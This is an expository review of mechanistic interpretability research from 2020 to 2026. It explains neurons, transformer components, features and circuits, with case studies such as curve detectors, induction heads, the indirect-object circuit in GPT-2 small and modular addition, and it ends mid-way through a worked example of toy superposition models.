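# Progress in understanding the insides of neural networks, 2020 to 2026

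## What it means to look inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by identifying its internal parts and how they interact. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good, so the rules it follows are somewhere in those numbers rather than in code written by engineers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the field's aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

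### The black-box problem

The people who run a neural network can print every stored number and intermediate result. With enough patience, they could redo the whole calculation on paper, since it consists mostly of multiplication and addition. But they lack an explanation of what the numbers stand for. In a bank's software, a programmer has named one quantity "balance" and another "interest rate". A network has no such names, and if it computes such a quantity at all, the quantity could be in one number or spread over thousands.

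Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can explain at a precise level why it chose one word over another. He credits the researcher Chris Olah with the remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", because developers set the conditions for growth but cannot easily predict or explain the structure that results. In the introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, its index of interpretability papers, Anthropic acknowledges of such systems that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

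Researchers can learn much about a neural network without looking inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes behavioural methods, which compare inputs with outputs, from attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. An attribution method might show that a classifier relied on the lower left of a photograph, but not what the network detected there or how it used that information.

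### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron is one unit in a network's layer. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function f. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the neuron's output is

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

One common choice of f keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 1 − 1 + 0.3, so the activation is 0.3. Inputs of 2 and 3 give −1.7, so the activation is zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer.

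Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then moves every weight a little in the helpful direction and repeats the process with more examples. No step assigns a meaning to any neuron, so if a neuron comes to represent something, that is a by-product of the search for better outputs.

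### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which repeat the same kind of layer many times. Suppose a model has to predict what comes after "The dog buried its". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the four words can count as one token. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table learned during training.

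Those four lists are the start of the residual stream, the running list of numbers per token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contributes two things, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP block. If h stands for a token's list, a for what attention adds and f for what the MLP block adds, then, as Rai and colleagues set it out, layer l computes

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l).

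Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token "its", a head scores the relevance of each token so far, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those tokens according to their weights. A head that gave most of its weight to "dog" would carry information about the dog forward to "its", where the model predicts the next token.

The MLP block contains the neurons and processes each token's position separately. Each neuron computes one activation from the token's list. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron's effect as adding its activation, multiplied by one fixed list of numbers, to the residual stream, so a larger activation adds more of that fixed list.

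After the last layer, the model converts the list at "its" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Bone" should get a high probability and "piano" a low one. An interpretability researcher wants to know which heads and neurons raised the probability of "bone", and what information they used.

### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as likely features of the token "dog". If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations on a token form a list of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 1,000 axes, called activation space. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space. A single neuron is the direction along one axis. Other directions combine neurons in fixed proportions, such as 0.8 times the first neuron's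 activation plus 0.6 times the second's. If a feature corresponds to that direction, the sum measures how strongly the feature is present.

Inside an MLP block, the function f acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neurons' axes apart from all other directions. Bereska and Gavves call these axes a privileged basis, and add that features can line up with it but don't have to. The residual stream has no such step, so there is little reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything on their own.

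Authors disagree about what counts as a "feature". Rai and colleagues use the word only for properties that people can interpret. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and allow that some may match no human concept. Under Rai and colleagues' definition, every feature is interpretable, so even a long list of features does not show how much of the network the list leaves out.

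A circuit is a set of features or components, along with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In the running example, it might consist of the head that brings "dog" forward and a few neurons that combine "dog" with "buried" to make "bone" a more likely prediction. The term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to features joined by weights in an image classifier.

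The same essay made famous a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something that cats and cars have in common, and concluded that it was not. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. They pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one at a time. They hypothesized that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

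### Three tests of an explanation

The easiest way to test a claim that a neuron stands for airplanes is to check for correlation, meaning whether the neuron becomes active when airplanes are present and stays quiet otherwise. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in this network is a small filter applied at every position in the picture. The researchers marked the regions where each unit was most active and measured their overlap with regions that a separate program had labelled with 1,825 visual concepts. One unit matched airplanes, although the training data had no labels for airplanes as objects. On a different collection of photographs, a simple threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from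 other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations, likewise shows that information is present. The network might not use that information, or the unit might be responding to something that accompanies airplanes, such as open sky.

Ablation means switching off an internal part to see what changes in the output. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of one layer by how much each mattered for recognising ski resorts. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four set to zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 off, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept only those 20 units and switched off the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was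 still 77.7%. These results show that the network uses the 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and that they don't just happen to be active on snowy pictures.

The third test is steering, which means raising or lowering an internal feature to change the model's behaviour. The same team tried this on a network that generates pictures of buildings. Switching on 20 units associated with doors made the network draw a door in a size and style that suited the building. This worked where there had been a window, but not on a tree or in the sky.

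Ablation and steering give stronger evidence than correlation because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest of the network fixed, so a difference in the output must come from the change. Both can still mislead, however. Ablation can miss a part that matters if other parts hold the same information. Steering can force a part to values that it never takes in normal use, so the result may be poor evidence of its ordinary role. Some features also do not change behaviour when steered. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour.

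### What researchers believed around 2020

According to Amodei, the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could understand neural networks from the inside. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, was an influential piece of evidence for this view. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit and found that the images had a visible theme. The images that most strongly activated random mixtures of units seemed to share themes just as often. They concluded that meaning lay in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units were no better a place to look for it than random mixtures of them. The evidence was thin because it rested on looking at the top few images by eye, which they acknowledged left a unit's behaviour on all other images unexplained.

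*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took as its default assumption that all directions in a layer are equally meaningful, and tested it. The researchers counted how many distinct visual concepts had a matching unit in a layer of 256 units. They then rotated the layer at random, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them, and counted again. The rotation loses no information, and a network adjusted for it gives exactly the same answers. If the assumption were true, the count should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. The count covers only concepts for which the researchers had labelled images, but that limit applies both before and after the rotation, so it does not explain the drop.

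In the same year, *Feature Visualization* (2017) improved the study of what makes a neuron fire. The method starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase one neuron's activation. The finished picture contains only what drove the neuron, so it separates causes from things that merely tend to appear alongside them. One neuron seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of pictures suggested that it responded to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture activated it too. The article took a middle position in the dispute over directions, finding that random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than neurons did. It also showed the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and took it as a sign that neurons might be the wrong unit of study.

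In a well-known example from language, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network (of an older type than the transformer) only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. When the researchers held it at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the matching tone, an early example of steering.

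OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), went too far in claiming that one neuron in a language model held almost all of the sentiment signal. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest removed that neuron from the review classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a second set of reviews, 100 neurons picked at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron. The other neurons evidently held much of the same information. Removing the neuron changed only the classifier, so the experiment does not settle how much the language model itself relied on the neuron when it generated text.

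By 2020 there was already good evidence against the soup view, and researchers were divided. Olah and colleagues reported that many researchers thought it almost obvious that meaningful neurons existed, while many others thought that the known examples were mistakes, or that image networks responded mainly to texture. Nobody had shown that most of a network could be understood this way, or that the approach would work on large language models.

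### Milestones, March 2020 to December 2026

- March 2020: Olah and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that researchers can understand the features and circuits of an image network.
- September 2020: Bau and colleagues combine correlation, ablation and steering in one study of single units.
- 2021: Elhage and colleagues find a circuit that continues repeated text in a toy language model, an example that Rai and colleagues explain in their review.
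- 2022: Elhage and colleagues build the toy model of superposition that Bereska and Gavves summarise.
- 2023: Bricken and colleagues apply sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into features, to a language model; Rai and colleagues treat it as a standard technique a year later.
- 2024: Anthropic finds more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, by Amodei's count.
- March 2025: Anthropic (2025) publishes a method for tracing circuits, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.
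- October 2025: Anthropic reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.
- December 2025: Anthropic trains models to answer questions about their own activations, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the company's feed.
- April 2026: Anthropic finds representations of emotion concepts that influence the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an entry that RSS Parrot dates to April 2.
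- October 2026: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own neurons are mostly readable.
- November 10, 2026: Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, publish the technical companion to that essay.
- November 23, 2026: Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.
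- November 28, 2026: inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replies that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them.

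## Case studies of single neurons and small circuits

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers analysed parts of several neural networks by hand. They picked one neuron or one narrow behaviour, worked out the mechanism behind it, and tested their explanation by changing the network or its input.

### Curves, cars and dogs in an image network

In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study as rigorously as features. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. They called all three claims speculative and compared them with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

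Their most thorough example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Images optimised to activate the neurons showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. Artificial drawings of curves also activated them, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

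The weights supported the same conclusion. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. For simpler detectors with a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve positioned along a longer one. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and reduce the neuron's activation.

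Olah and colleagues then discarded the trained weights and set new ones by hand, following their account of the algorithm. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is a harder test than looking at pictures, because a mistaken account would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. Many of the smaller weights still had no explanation, and the neurons might occasionally fire for something other than a curve.

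The study also found features that nobody had thought to look for, such as high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

The car circuit is a simple example of features combining. A neuron in a later layer responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer then spread this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, leaving no neuron just for cars. The earlier layer had already distinguished cars from dogs, so the mixing could not come from a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was using superposition to save neurons, which would do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared in the same place.

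"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) describes a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and argues that it detects them as unrelated things because images optimised to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Examples like this persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated features together, although Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the essay, argued in 2026 that the field had misread them.

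The evidence for universality was weaker. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also appeared in the image networks AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet, but the essay called this evidence anecdotal. Nobody had yet compared whole circuits across networks.

### Neurons for a subject in pictures and words

In March 2021, OpenAI announced that it had found more abstract neurons in CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text. One neuron fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. Neuroscientists had earlier found a human brain cell that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

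The full study, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), found neurons in CLIP for regions, emotions and famous people, among other subjects. For comparison, it shows a neuron from InceptionV1 that responds to people's faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces. CLIP does not have a neuron for every person it can recognize. The researchers found none for Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for the television series *Friends* fires for her.

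The researchers tested their interpretation of CLIP's finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", by adding such text to a picture of a dog. This could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Even handwritten words in a photograph often caused the model to misclassify it. Other neurons, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, reflected prejudices that CLIP had learned from its training data.

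OpenAI judged most of the neurons in one version of CLIP to be easy to interpret, though its announcement gave no percentage or scoring rule. CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in photographs, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron, or a simple combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city" that represented it. They suspected that the information was in a direction or a more complicated shape in activation space. Goh and colleagues also note that a neuron's behaviour sometimes changes distinctly between medium and strong activations, so the images that activate it most can be a misleading guide to its behaviour at lower activations.

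### Reading the weights of a small transformer

Language models needed different methods, because attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with transformers that had at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLP blocks.

Suppose xᵢ is the list of numbers in the residual stream for token i. An attention head does two things with it:

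score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

W_QK and W_OV are tables of numbers fixed by training. The first line gives the relevance score of an earlier token j for the current token i, by comparing a "query" made from token i with a "key" made from token j. In the second line, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that results from that score, and a head "attends" to a token when this weight is large. W_QK alone determines where a head attends, and W_OV determines what it adds once it attends there, so researchers can study the two separately.

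In a one-layer model, each head receives only the tokens, so Elhage and colleagues could multiply the weights together to get tables showing how tokens affect one another. A table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, but the largest are easy to read. Most of these large entries make a token more likely if it has appeared before. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied tokens.

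The tables also explained some odd mistakes. To learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head has to attend from both "in" and "at" back to "keep". Attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of this model to understanding a huge linear regression. They fully understood the algorithm, but the tables were far too big for anyone to keep in mind.

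### An induction head, step by step

In a two-layer model, an attention head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the main result was the induction head. When a token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

One test used the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursley" appears repeatedly. The model splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the phrase has appeared once and the text has now reached the second "urs".

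1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "leys", it adds information to the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head makes a query from the second "urs" and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. Its W_QK gives a high score to positions where the preceding token was the same as the current one.
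3. The first "leys" is such a position, so the head attends to it.
4. The head's W_OV copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

Without the first step, the second "urs" could still match the first "urs", but that position holds no information about what came after it. If the text has no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and does almost nothing.

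Induction heads can also cause errors. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined the first mention of "Mrs Potter" in a text that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice. After a model developed induction heads, its prediction at this point got worse, because it predicted that "D" would again follow "Mrs".

A model's behavior on familiar text is weak evidence for the induction mechanism, since the model might know which words usually go together. Elhage and colleagues therefore generated a sequence of random tokens and repeated it three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Every induction head in the model also had weights consistent with the mechanism, with a W_OV suited to copying and a W_QK suited to matching shifted tokens.

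### Induction heads and learning from context

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's average loss at the 50th token with its average loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

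The study covered 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, the difference in log-probability of the right token between positions 50 and 500 jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, so the typical probability at position 500 rose from at most 1.2 times that at position 50 to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot build ordinary induction heads, showed neither change.

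Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers intervened. They altered the attention heads so that each key could mix information from the current and previous tokens, which lets induction heads form in one layer instead of two. One-layer models then learned from context too, and deeper models did so earlier in training. The researchers also ablated heads and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

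The evidence for large models was weaker. The team had no ablations for them, and in some cases had only 15 snapshots from all of training. They acknowledged that large models might learn many ways of combining layers at the same point in training, and that induction heads might be only the easiest to spot. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random sequences but also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. These heads make the broad claim plausible, but a few examples are not enough to establish how much in-context learning such heads account for.

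Later work supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three language models that had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply in the one with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence for this kind of task, but it doesn't show that induction heads matter as much for everything a model learns from a conversation or a document.

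Theorists have also begun to explain when these heads appear. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simplified transformer and task, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length.

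### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small handles a piece of ordinary language use. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and nobody had simplified it for the study. The researchers gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a bottle to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

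Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1.

Wang and colleagues searched for the heads responsible by working backwards from the output, using a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent to a chosen later part of the model with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrank, that connection mattered. They then looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had just found, and ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

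| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Provide the same signal by using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
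| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the main name movers are off |

The induction heads did something different here than in the small models. Their output mainly pointed to the position of the first "John", so knowing what a head does in one setting may not be enough to explain what it does in another.

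When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the gap between the scores fell by only 5% because backup heads unexpectedly took over. A simple ablation would have made the name movers seem almost unimportant. The researchers guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but did not test this.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether they had found the whole circuit. When they knocked out all other heads, the 26 heads kept 87% of the original gap. They called this faithfulness, and explained that a faithful circuit may still be incomplete. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one alone will look faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one will leave out the other.

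Their test for completeness was to damage the circuit and the full model in the same way and see whether they still behaved alike. Let F be the average gap between the two names' scores, M the full model, C the circuit, and K any group of heads taken from the circuit. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every possible K. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. Random subsets gave small differences, as did removing one of the seven groups at a time. But a search that built K step by step to make the difference as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original 3.56. The circuit had failed the hardest test, and the damaging subsets mostly mixed heads from several groups with no obvious logic.

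The extra tests were useful because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one. Random knockouts quickly showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Both circuits did badly in the search for the worst case.

The account led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

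The circuit has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reused the task because it is easy to score and researchers can compare new findings with the known heads. However, an AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may be repeating what it read in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an account of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5 that names the main groups of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

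### Addition modulo 113

The most complete explanation from this period is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studies a one-layer transformer trained only to add two numbers modulo 113. Numbers modulo 113 wrap around to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

Someone writing a program for this would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead learned to turn numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and going once around the circle takes care of the wrapping. The attention heads and the MLP block compute the sine and cosine of the combined angle by identities from school trigonometry:

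cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the last part of the network uses another identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

One frequency would barely distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. If the five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

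Nanda and colleagues checked this account from the inputs to the outputs. The network gives 113 scores for each of 113 × 113 pairs of numbers, or about 1.4 million scores. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in these scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the activations of those neurons with the values this second formula gave, the network's accuracy did not change and its loss rose by 3%.

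Ablation led to the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The parts that the explanation left out were therefore mostly noise for this task.

The account of addition comes close to a full explanation because it covers every possible input, describes what each stage computes, and can replace most of the network without hurting performance. By comparison, the indirect-object circuit covers one type of sentence and explains little about the MLP blocks. The account of addition is still an approximation, and 79 neurons did not fit its formula well enough to count as matches.

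The network was trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon memorised them, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues showed that the trigonometric method had been developing since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with this method.

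Later researchers accepted the explanation but found that it did not apply to every network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called the evidence for it strong and built on it to study other mathematical operations. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other teams found that changing the training settings could produce a different circuit for the same sums, and that networks without attention used many more frequencies. These findings count against a strong form of universality, although the 2025 paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that would cover the different circuits.

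Multiplication modulo a prime took longer to explain. Researchers who looked for the same kind of waves found that the network seemed to use all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the difficulty to the choice of mathematical tool. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the study ordered the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network had learned to multiply by adding exponents.

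### Cherry-picking, typicality and scale

One well-tested case is enough to show that trained networks can have interpretable parts, but not that such parts are typical, because researchers chose examples they had a good chance of understanding. Wang and colleagues said they picked their task partly because it had an interpretable solution.

DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important to performance than the confusing ones. An accurate catalogue of easily interpreted neurons could therefore leave out much of what a network depends on. Meta AI (2020) added that researchers often study neurons that respond most to one type of image, partly because such neurons are intuitive.

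Olah and colleagues replied that thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons had convinced them that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in the space of neuron activations, was understandable. They also argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They answered the complaint that the work was too qualitative by comparing it to the discovery of cells under the microscope, which was also qualitative.

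The point about falsifiability is a good answer to the suspicion that the curve detectors are an illusion. Neither it nor the microscope analogy addresses the concern that researchers selected unusual examples, because a true account of one neuron gives no information about its neighbours. Publishing everything is a better response to that concern, because readers can then check how unusual the examples are. OpenAI released images for every neuron in the version of CLIP it had studied, and Elhage and colleagues published complete lists of the largest table entries alongside their favourite examples. Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis with other network depths, amounts of training data and prime numbers, and got broadly similar results.

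These studies did not show that the method would work on large models. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name. Nanda and colleagues wrote that analyzing even their tiny network had taken a lot of manual work, and that automated methods seemed necessary for larger models. Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in larger models in 2025.

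MLP blocks were the greatest obstacle to understanding language models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and that many attention heads interact with them. The clearest way forward was to find neurons that could be interpreted individually, as in InceptionV1, but Elhage and colleagues had little success doing this in language models.

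## Theory and toy models: how a network could store more features than neurons

Researchers usually attributed the shortage of readable neurons in language models to superposition, the idea from *Zoom In* that features outnumber neurons and overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* that there was little evidence for superposition, and that researchers often treated it as the default because it seemed intuitively more compelling than the alternatives.

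### Room for extra directions

In a space with n axes, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. Features in such directions don't interfere with each other, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has room for 1,000 of them. If the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, far more fit, and the number grows exponentially with n.

When two directions overlap, activity in one feature looks like slight activity in the other. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time. For instance, most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Mathematicians who study compressed sensing already knew that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero.

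### A network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so researchers can't count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by making up the features and training tiny networks to store them.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter list h, with m numbers, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

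h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each of these directions. The list b holds a bias for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. For each input, the loss is

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real network, importance would correspond to how much a feature improves the predictions. A detector for floppy ears is important to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

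Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features, one for each dimension, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it can store more features as they become sparser. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions, it kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and 80 features in 20, followed a similar pattern.

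The ReLU helps because it makes some interference harmless. If two features point in opposite directions, activity in one pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets that negative value to zero. A negative bias can also cancel small positive errors. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds error, and the researchers showed that the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

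### Five features on a pentagon

The pentagon is small enough to work out by hand. Call the features A, B, C, D and E, in order around the pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. All five directions have the same length r and the same bias b. Suppose only A is active, with a value of 1. For the network to read it back correctly, A's output must be 1 and its neighbours' outputs must be 0:

A: r² + b = 1

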